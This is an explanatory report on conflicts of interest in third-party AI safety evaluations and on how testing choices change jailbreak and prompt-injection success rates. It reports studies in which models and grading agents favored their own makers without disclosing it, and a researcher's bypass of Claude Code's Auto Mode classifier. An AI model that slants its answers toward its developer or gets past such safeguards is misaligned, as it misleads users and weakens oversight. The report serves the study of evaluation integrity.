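# Conflicts of interest when companies that depend on, compete with or partner with AI labs publish safety evaluations of them

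## Who tests AI models, and what ties them to the companies they test

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model helps people do harm, resists attempts to misuse it, or misbehaves while working on a task. Model providers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models and sell access to them or release them, run many of these tests on their own models. Outside organizations run others and publish the results. Many of these organizations also do business with the provider by reselling its models, selling protection for them, or receiving money from the provider for the testing, and some compete with it.

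An outside evaluator that depends on, competes with or partners with the lab whose model it tests has a conflict of interest, because it has a financial stake in what it tells readers about the model's behavior. Its results may still be sound. By autumn 2026, the problem had reached the general news. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the field's independence.

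### What an evaluation produces, and who uses it

The simplest product is a score. Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models through its Azure cloud, scores models with HarmBench, a public collection of prompts that try to draw harmful behavior out of a model, on topics from chemical weapons to copyright violation. The score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a tester gets the model to do what it should refuse, so lower is better. Microsoft's Chang Liu (2025) conceded in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that no single open benchmark covers all of model safety, and that such tests can overestimate or underestimate how a model does in real use.

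*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, scores four leading models by the dollar cost of breaking their safeguards rather than by a percentage. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 per model, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks the testers tried.

Rankings put scores in order, and some also depend heavily on judgment. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts read evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and gave each company a US-style letter grade. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

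Written assessments are harder to compare but usually more informative. Providers summarize them in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives a fairly detailed account of how the company arranges them. For GPT-5, outside teams examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its own experiments and recommend changes, and it noted which recommendations it adopted. OpenAI counts both as outside assessment, although the gpt-oss reviewers were checking OpenAI's own tests.

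Corporate buyers use the scores to choose between models. Microsoft's leaderboard will probably influence what customers buy through Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, which relays a Financial Times report. Providers use outside findings when they decide how to release a model. Regulators are the newest users. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

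An error in a safety evaluation can affect buyers and regulators differently. If a tester uses weak attacks that make every model look ten points safer than it is, a buyer comparing two models still picks the safer one, but a regulator deciding whether either is safe enough may get the wrong answer. If the tester uses weak attacks only on a model it favors, the results mislead the buyer too.

### First, second and third parties

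In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, sorts evaluators by their relation to the developer. The developer itself is the first party, its contractors are second parties, and outsiders without such a link are third parties. The report argues for third-party evaluation on the grounds that thousands of people are willing to test models, that they bring a range of backgrounds, and that they lack "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers.

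Not everyone uses "third party" this way, so the term alone is not informative. OpenAI calls its outside assessors third parties. It offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result. It also has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the California scheme, assessors who work under those contracts look like second parties. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, likewise describes third-party assessors as engaged by the developer, at the times and depths most likely to give a useful test.

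Academic papers disagree about what counts as a third-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited company hires it, and a third party only if the company does not, as with a regulator or a journalist. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes third-party audits as the work of "ostensibly independent" parties engaged for the job, and places the work of journalists and academics outside the conventional meaning of an audit.

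*Conformity assessment* (2020), ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for product testing, is stricter. It defines a first party as anyone who provides, owns, invests in or promotes the product, including an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control. A second party is anyone with a user's interest in the product, including purchasers and regulators acting for consumers. Under these definitions, a start-up that builds on Anthropic's Claude and publishes a safety test of it is a second party, while an investor in Anthropic who published one would be a first party.

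Even this scheme counts some testers with conflicts of interest as third parties, because the label depends mostly on who hires or controls the tester rather than on what the tester stands to gain. A rival lab qualifies because the provider does not control it and, unless it uses the model, it has no interest in the model as a user. A security company also qualifies if it tests a model without being asked and then sells protection against the weaknesses it found.

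ISO/IEC addresses the gap by defining two more terms. Independence is freedom from another organization's control or authority, and impartiality is objectivity about the outcome. Writers on AI evaluation tend to use "independence" for both, and this broader sense is more useful. It means freedom from ties and controls that could influence what an evaluator tests, finds or publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, OpenAI's rule on payment removes one reason to slant a finding, but its right of approval still gives it some control over publication. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want readers to know whether the developer pays the tester, what the tester may disclose, and how much time and access the tester had.

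### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had financial relationships with the companies whose products they judge. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 Institute of Medicine report, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest.

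The primary interest is the purpose of the job. In medicine, that includes patients' welfare and sound research. For a safety evaluator, it is an accurate account of how the model behaves. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits. Conflict policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, though the committee did not think it necessarily more corrupting than the rest. Avoiding a harm can also count as a benefit, according to *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*. A company has this kind of interest if its product would stop working when the provider cut off its access.

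*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that an interest becomes a conflict only when other people rely on the interested party's judgment. By this standard, a bank that tests a model privately before buying it has many interests but no conflict, because it is judging for itself. The bank does have a conflict if it builds a product on the model and then publishes the test to guide others.

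A conflict of interest also differs from bias, which is an actual distortion of the result, and from dishonesty, which is a distortion somebody knows about. The Institute of Medicine's committee said that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. Bias can occur without a conflict, as when a disinterested academic picks an out-of-date benchmark. A conflict can also bias a result without anybody lying. The committee cited social science research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people may not be aware of the influence.

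People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money affect their work. The committee answered that outsiders can rarely determine motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. Others ask readers to judge the work and ignore the finances. The committee replied that many of the people affected cannot judge the work, that those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls in which acceptance depends on trust.

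That second reply carries over to AI quite well when the model is unreleased, because only the provider's chosen testers can examine it. It carries over less well when the model is released and the test's prompts are public, because a competent skeptic can rerun the test, although most buyers won't.

Conflicts also differ in severity. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* summarizes the Institute of Medicine's method for judging severity, which considers how likely undue influence is and how serious the harm would be. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. A tester who chooses the prompts, attacks and grading method has a lot of discretion.

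### Five ties between evaluators and providers

The table lists the ties that recur among organizations that publish safety results. "Safer" means the tie could make a model look safer than it is, and "less safe" means the opposite. No entry is a finding that a company distorted a result.

| Tie | Example | Direction of the possible push |
|---|---|---|
| Building on or hosting the model | Microsoft, which ranks models that it also sells | Safer, for the models that earn it money |
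| Selling protection or rankings | Gray Swan, which sells AI security software and runs a public tracker of model behavior | Less safe for unprotected models; safer for providers that are customers |
| Competing | Anthropic, which has tested OpenAI's models | Less safe for the rival; safer if two rivals go easy on each other |
| Sharing owners or funders | Scale AI, in which Meta holds a stake | Safer for the owner's models; less safe for the owner's competitors |
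| Being paid as a partner | Accenture, in its work for Anthropic | Safer, or silent about whatever might cost the next contract |

Several of these ties create opposing incentives, most clearly for Gray Swan. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, announced that the company had raised $40 million and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its platform's users. Enterprises buy Gray Swan's software to block dangerous model behavior, so alarming test results help it sell that software. But it also has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, because they are customers too, and it advertises their system cards' citations of its tests as a mark of trust. Nobody can tell from the ties alone which incentive is stronger.

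An evaluator's ownership can change while it keeps publishing. In June 2025, Meta bought a minority, non-voting stake in Scale AI (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025), and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta. Scale has long supplied labeled training data to Google and OpenAI. It also ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards, which measure safety alignment among other things, according to *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* by Scale's head of research, Bing Liu (2025). An AI lab can also buy an evaluator outright. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, a company whose software finds weaknesses in AI systems.

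Shared funding is harder to establish, and it extends to nonprofits that sell nothing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR, one of these evaluators: would a reasonable outsider who knew every detail trust the assessment materially less? The essay gives no example of a funding link changing a finding, so it is weak evidence about whether any given result is wrong. Its argument doesn't strictly need such an example, because it concerns public confidence, which the Institute of Medicine's committee treated as a purpose of conflict policies in its own right.

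The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for evaluators who work inside a lab. No frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no reward should depend on the findings. The lab could still pay an ordinary fee. The condition about other business would most affect consultancies and technology partners, for whom an evaluation may be a small part of what they sell to the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, freedom from commercial or political influence, and calls for exploring ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

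### Why tied companies publish so much of the evidence

Outside safety testing depends on providers agreeing to it, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted. OpenAI has given selected assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the model's written reasoning, none of which ordinary customers get. Outsiders without an agreement can test released products, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that providers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for protection from these risks. Rivals need permission too. According to SQ Magazine, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its models over unauthorized use, then restored limited access so that the two could test each other's models.

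Testing also takes skill and money. OpenAI said it asked outsiders only to review the gpt-oss experiments because running them required infrastructure and expertise uncommon outside the major labs. That explanation suits OpenAI's interests, but it is plausible for training runs on that scale. Gray Swan has a commercial business supporting its research, and more than 15,000 people attack models in its public competitions. The company has collected over a million records of these attacks and trains its products on them. An unfunded academic group would struggle to match those resources.

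Without evaluations from companies with ties to AI developers, readers would depend even more on the developers themselves, who have the largest stake in how their models look. According to Bommasani and colleagues, most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose. That disclosure is patchy, with major developers averaging 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them in a 2024 index. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Groups such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run their own tests on released models, but *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* complains that their results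 are not the ones people cite most often.

Even the Future of Life Institute's grades rely heavily on what companies disclose. Its panel worked from model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The panel put OpenAI ahead on risk assessment partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers, including the assessors OpenAI offers to pay.

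## How a tester's choices change a safety score

A tester can greatly change a safety score without misreporting anything. The tester chooses which hazards to cover, which models and versions to test, how to set them up, how hard to attack them, who or what grades the answers, how to combine the grades, and which results to publish. Reasonable people choose differently at each step, so a tester with a stake in the outcome can usually defend the option that suits it. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies critical of AI tests and found that misaligned incentives and gaming of results came up repeatedly.

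A Cisco study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), measures the effect of several of these choices. Cisco sells AI Defense, a product that tests companies' AI systems and filters their inputs and outputs, so it gains if buyers think that models need outside protection. Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in two ways. In the single-turn test, the attacker sent one prompt and got one answer, 2,006 times per model. In the multi-turn test, the attacker held a conversation and could change approach after a refusal, with 6,986 attacks across all the models.

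### Hazards, models and settings

Attack success rates depend heavily on the hazard. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 61% of the time on murder and under 4% on bomb threats. Each figure comes from fewer than 80 attacks, so both are rough, but the gap is much too large to be chance. Without publishing inaccurate figures, a company that hosts models could fill a test with hazards that models reliably refuse to help with, and a company that sells filters could choose hazards that models often help with.

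Cisco's researchers mixed prompts chosen for breadth with prompts that already had a high success rate. Conley and Chang caution that the rates therefore describe this set of prompts, not how often such harm happens in the world. This is a normal way to build a stress test, but it also raises the success rates, which helps a company that sells protection.

A tester can also distort a ranking by keeping only the prompts that certain models fail. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which promotes its authors' own testing platform, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. According to the paper, the exam's organizers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer. The same can happen with attack prompts. Suppose that models A and B each fail on 10% of prompts, and that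 their failures are independent. A tester who keeps only the prompts that broke A will report a failure rate near 100% for A and about 10% for B. This can happen unintentionally, because attackers tend to develop prompts against the model they can access most easily and keep the ones that work.

A provider can also pick a safety test that tracks general ability. Eriksson and colleagues point to evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with how capable a model is, a problem critics call "safetywashing". On such a test, a provider's newest model will probably look safer than its last one even if nobody has worked on its safety.

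A company's score also depends on which of its models the tester chooses. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.68% of the time against GPT-5.4 but only 12.18% of the time against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. A rival writing about OpenAI's models could feature the higher rate, and a reseller could feature the lower one. The newest version does not always score better. The attacks succeeded 16.20% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 11.16% against the older Opus 4.5.

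xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with or without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn attack success rate from 88.30% to 43.47% in an otherwise identical test, a larger effect than the choice of version had. Someone who wanted Grok to look bad could test it with reasoning off and truthfully say that customers can buy it that way.

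Testers also choose whether to include the protections around a model. Cisco said that it tested the models without the filters and custom instructions a finished product might have. This is sensible for comparing models, but it leaves out the kind of protection Cisco sells. A provider may prefer to test with every protection turned on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5 had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's system card, but only with an added safeguard, Auto Mode, turned on.

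### How hard the tester attacks

Suppose that each attempt to break a model succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt to break a model's safeguards independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 2% for one attempt, about 18% for ten and about 87% for a hundred. A company that sells protection has a reason to publish the 87% figure, while a company that resells the model has a reason to publish the 2% figure. Both choices are defensible, because real attackers do keep trying, but the rate per attempt is easier to compare between models.

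Unequal effort distorts comparisons the most. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of breaking on any one attempt and a second has a 0.5% chance. If the tester attacks the first model once and the second ten times, the first scores 2% and the second about 5%, so the second looks worse even though it is four times less likely to break on each attempt. This could easily happen by accident, since an evaluator that has spent months attacking one provider's models will have better attacks for those than for anyone else's.

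Readers need to know how many attempts a rate covers. According to The Decoder, the 2.0% that the security company Gray Swan measured for Opus 5 is the rate after 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate per attempt would be roughly 0.13%.

Real attempts are not independent. If a model always fails on 2% of prompts and never fails on the rest, repeating every prompt a hundred times still gives a 2% failure rate. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. The formula shows how much effort can matter, but it can't reliably convert one tester's score into another's.

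Cisco's two tests show how far apart two defensible measurements can be. These are the rates for some of the models that Conley and Chang tested:

| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
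| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate of all 15 models, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate. Anthropic and Amazon could each cite this study to show that its own model came first.

The gap between the columns reflects more than the attacker's persistence. All three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test, by 26 to 35 points, which is hard to explain by persistence alone. Cisco organized the two tests around different categories of content. It also counted the share of multi-turn attacks that succeeded, with an average of nearly five attacks per conversation. Counting the share of conversations in which any attack succeeded would probably have produced higher numbers. The study supports its main claim that a single-turn score is a poor guide to how a model holds up in a longer exchange, but it is weaker evidence of how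 much more often attacks succeed when an attacker persists.

### Two results for Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask the user to approve many of them, but in Auto Mode a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August and supported it with several tests, including one that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs.

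That test covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the closest equivalent mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

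A result of zero in 720 attempts would rule out a true rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence if the attempts were independent. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario have a lot in common. Counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

The comparison with OpenAI also involved choices, not all of which favored Anthropic, and readers can weigh them only because Anthropic published them. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, which may have made them more effective against Claude than against GPT. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at a lower setting. It connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of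 its safeguard a week before the announcement, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this could change the results.

The same announcement also reports less favorable results from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warned against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, which is fair because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, but the 0% figure also comes from an artificial test.

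On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). He tested how the commissioned result would hold up against an attack designed for this particular target, and reported success rates of 60 to 80% on a small sample. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives the counts as three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of another. Three in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and even the low end of that range is well above zero.

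The two tests may not have measured the same thing. The programmer Willison (2026) first described Rehberger's work as an attack on Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection. Three days later, after a reader's comment, he added that it was not a classic case, because the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, Anthropic's position was that the behavior was working as designed. How an attack is classified determines whether it counts toward the published score, though the classification probably doesn't matter to a user whose computer has run the attacker's code. In a commissioned test, the company and its contractor choose the classification.

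The two results are compatible. The commissioned test is decent evidence that Auto Mode stops a range of attacks prepared without access to it. Rehberger showed that a skilled person who studies the product can get through. The commissioned test was unlikely to reveal this because its 72 scenarios were written in advance. Outside researchers also have an incentive to report failures, since they earn recognition for finding them, and they rarely write up attacks that didn't work.

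### The judge model as a hidden tie

Large tests produce more answers than people can comfortably read, so testers often use a judge model, an AI model that reads the answers and decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge often comes from a company whose models are in the test. Even an evaluator with no business relationship with any provider can become connected to one this way, and readers may not find out. Cisco's study, for example, relied on success labels from Cisco's existing testing process and does not say how much of that labeling was automatic or how often the graders agreed.

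Small grading errors matter most when models rarely give harmful answers. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 20 prompts out of 1,000, and the judge catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 1% of one model's safe answers and 3% of the other's, their scores will be about 3% and 5%. The second model then looks much more dangerous than the first, even though the judge graded at least 97% of each model's answers correctly.

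Researchers have looked for AI judges' favoritism toward their own model family mostly in tests of quality, where a judge decides which answer is better. This favoritism is hard to measure because a judge from a strong model family may give that family high scores simply because its answers are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers and counts only the difference as bias.

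*Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges, but not Llama and Mistral judges, tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families. Many of the effects were small, but they could change a ranking because all the models scored highly. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small effects in both directions. Compared with the other judges, a Gemma judge favored its own family by 3.80% and a Llama judge by 2.63%, while a Qwen judge marked its family down by 2.78%.

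Some judges show much larger preferences for their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found a range from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, where a negative number means the judge rated its own answers lower than other judges did. A judge from an uninvolved company may not fully solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favored models that behave like them, regardless of which company made those models.

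Some judges give higher scores to models from their own family, but you can't predict the direction of a judge's bias from who made it. It is also unclear how well these findings apply to safety tests, because deciding whether an answer would help someone build a weapon is a different task from deciding whether it is well written. A preference for a familiar style may affect safety scores less.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models favor the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates. Judge models then rated how favorable each answer was. The researchers adjusted statistically for the answering model, the story, the judge and the template, so that a generally positive model or a minor scandal would not look like favoritism. The partiality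 score is the remaining difference between how favorably a company's models discussed their maker and how favorably they discussed the other companies. A score of 1 would mean that the models were always entirely favorable to their maker and entirely unfavorable to the others, and 0 would mean no difference.

xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the four. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. In all four companies with an effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. That may be progress, but the newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

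*Corporate Loyalty* measures favoritism in what models tell users, which is only indirect evidence about how they grade. Finke and Casper did check whether their judges were more lenient on answers about scandals at the judge's own maker, and found no noticeable effect. The largest estimate, 0.016 for Alibaba, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But because the check compared the judge's maker with the company in the news story, it leaves open whether judges favor answers written by models from their own family.

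Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, also mostly studied answers to users. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a particular study, usually as a reason to move, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The tests don't rank companies fairly, because the researchers developed most of them on Claude models.

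In one grading experiment, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write four answers to each question. They randomly labeled the answers as the work of Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and asked coding agents to pick the best one. An unbiased grader would choose each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labeled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labeled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex showed no preference for its own company's labels on the proofs, but it did on a set of everyday questions.

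Both agents also preferred the labels of more capable models, so some of their bias was probably a shortcut rather than loyalty. Betley and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the agents' own ratings of the models' abilities did not match their choices. Neither agent mentioned the labels in the text it wrote for the user. Telling the agents to load only what they needed for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both.

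Testers can therefore take the easy precaution of hiding the models' names from the judge. A judge might still recognize a family's style, so it would be better to also use judge models from several companies and have people check a sample. Avoiding provider models altogether is harder. Finke and Casper used Google's Gemini to select their news stories, and Betley and colleagues used a Claude model to classify whether the other models had admitted to bias.

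### Adding up the results and choosing what to publish

Even if everyone agrees on every grade, the tester still has to combine thousands of them into a score. Suppose attacks on model A succeed 1% of the time for weapons and 20% for profanity, while the figures for model B are 5% and 4%. A simple average gives A 10.5% and B 4.5%, so B looks safer. If weapons count for nine-tenths of the score, A gets 2.9% and B gets 4.9%, so A looks safer. The second weighting seems more sensible to me when one harm is far worse than the others, but no test result can show how much worse it is.

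A score can also give some hazards more weight than others without the tester stating any weights. Cisco pooled all the attempts within each group of results, so a hazard with more prompts had more effect on that group's score.

The last choice is what to publish. Wohnig and colleagues describe how developers can highlight the subsets of a test on which their model does well and give readers the impression that it does well on the whole test. A tester can similarly run several evaluations and release only the one whose results it prefers. Every published number would be accurate, but readers could not tell what was missing unless the tester had published its plan in advance.

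*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few providers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and publish only the score they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If ten equally good versions get scores that differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above their true level. Chatbot Arena measures user preference rather than safety, but this kind of selection would raise a safety score in the same way.

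The study had a conflict of interest too, because researchers at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, led it together with academics. The leaderboard's operator replied that any provider could submit more models, and that one company's decision to test more often did not make the system unfair to the others. The operator did say it would revise its sampling in response to a recommendation about how often each model appears in votes, but this change would not make the unpublished scores public.

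## Companies that build on or host the models they rate

A company that builds a product on another company's AI model usually rents access through an API, which lets its software send requests to the model and receive answers. The provider sets the price, limits usage, chooses who gets new models first, and can end the arrangement. A customer that publishes a safety test of the model is therefore judging a supplier that could seriously harm its business.

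### What a supplier can give and withhold

Prices matter most to products that use a model heavily. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (word fragments) sent by a customer and $50 per million returned. Customers who can pay may still face usage limits. In summer 2025, Anthropic announced new limits for Claude Code, citing explosive demand and some breaches of its terms, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*.

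Early access matters because a product without the newest model can quickly look out of date. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, the coding start-up Windsurf said it had no direct access on launch day. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf's competitors Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it.

A supplier can also give a customer publicity. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, which uses models from Anthropic and other providers alongside Cognition's own. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have asked Cognition to try unreleased models on a private coding test, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Using Cognition's Coding Test*. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 8, 2026) presents another Cognition test, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's code. It tests capability, not safety. Claude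 Opus 4.8 came first with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

The next day, Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 cited the new model's top score on FrontierCode. A month later, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) featured Cognition's head of research praising Fable 5 and promoted both companies' products. Anthropic would have had no reason to publicize a test that put its model last. Cognition may well have tested every model fairly, and Lu and colleagues credited GPT-5.5 with better value because it used up to four times fewer tokens than Opus 4.8. But outsiders can't easily check the scores, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data.

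### When a bad result is worth publishing

A company usually wants the model inside its product to look safe. If the maker of a coding tool reports that attackers can easily hijack the underlying model, its customers will reasonably conclude that attackers can hijack the tool too. The report could cost the company sales even if the model's supplier never reacts.

A company can also have an incentive to publish a bad result. It can use the result to explain a move to another supplier or to negotiate a lower price.

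A simple rule captures the trade-off. A company that cares only about money publishes an adverse finding when

G > p × V

where G is the expected gain in reputation and sales, p is the probability that publishing leads the supplier to retaliate, and V is the value of the access at risk. The numbers below are invented.

| | Small company, one supplier | Large company, four suppliers |
|---|---|---|
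| Value of the access at risk (V) | $4 million | $10 million |
| Probability of retaliation (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss (p × V) | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected gain from publishing (G) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

The large company has more money at risk, even though it could move some of its work to its other suppliers. It publishes because the supplier is less likely to retaliate against a customer whose business it wants to keep. If the probability of retaliation rose above 1.5%, the large company would not publish either. The small company would publish if it signed a second supplier and cut the value at risk to $1 million, because its expected loss would fall to $50,000.

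The probability in the rule is the company's own estimate, so a company that fears retaliation can withhold a finding even if the supplier would never have retaliated. The estimate also covers only the risk that publishing adds, so a company that expects to lose access anyway has little reason to withhold a finding.

The rule is crude because it leaves out honesty and legal duties and treats retaliation as all or nothing, when a supplier could instead end a discount or leave the customer out of the next early release. But it shows how dependence can distort the public record even when no one alters a result. If ten small companies test the same model and the four that find a serious problem stay silent, readers see only six reassuring reports.

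### Whether the threat is real

In June 2025 Anthropic ended nearly all of the start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's warning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. Reports had just emerged that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It withdrew the models from its free and trial users unless they supplied their own access key, and offered them a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

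Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that OpenAI's reported takeover of Windsurf was the main reason Windsurf lost its access to Claude, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* recounted that OpenAI's bid then failed, and Google and Cognition divided Windsurf between them.

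Later that summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing its own models with Claude on coding, writing, and safety prompts about subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry and helped improve safety.

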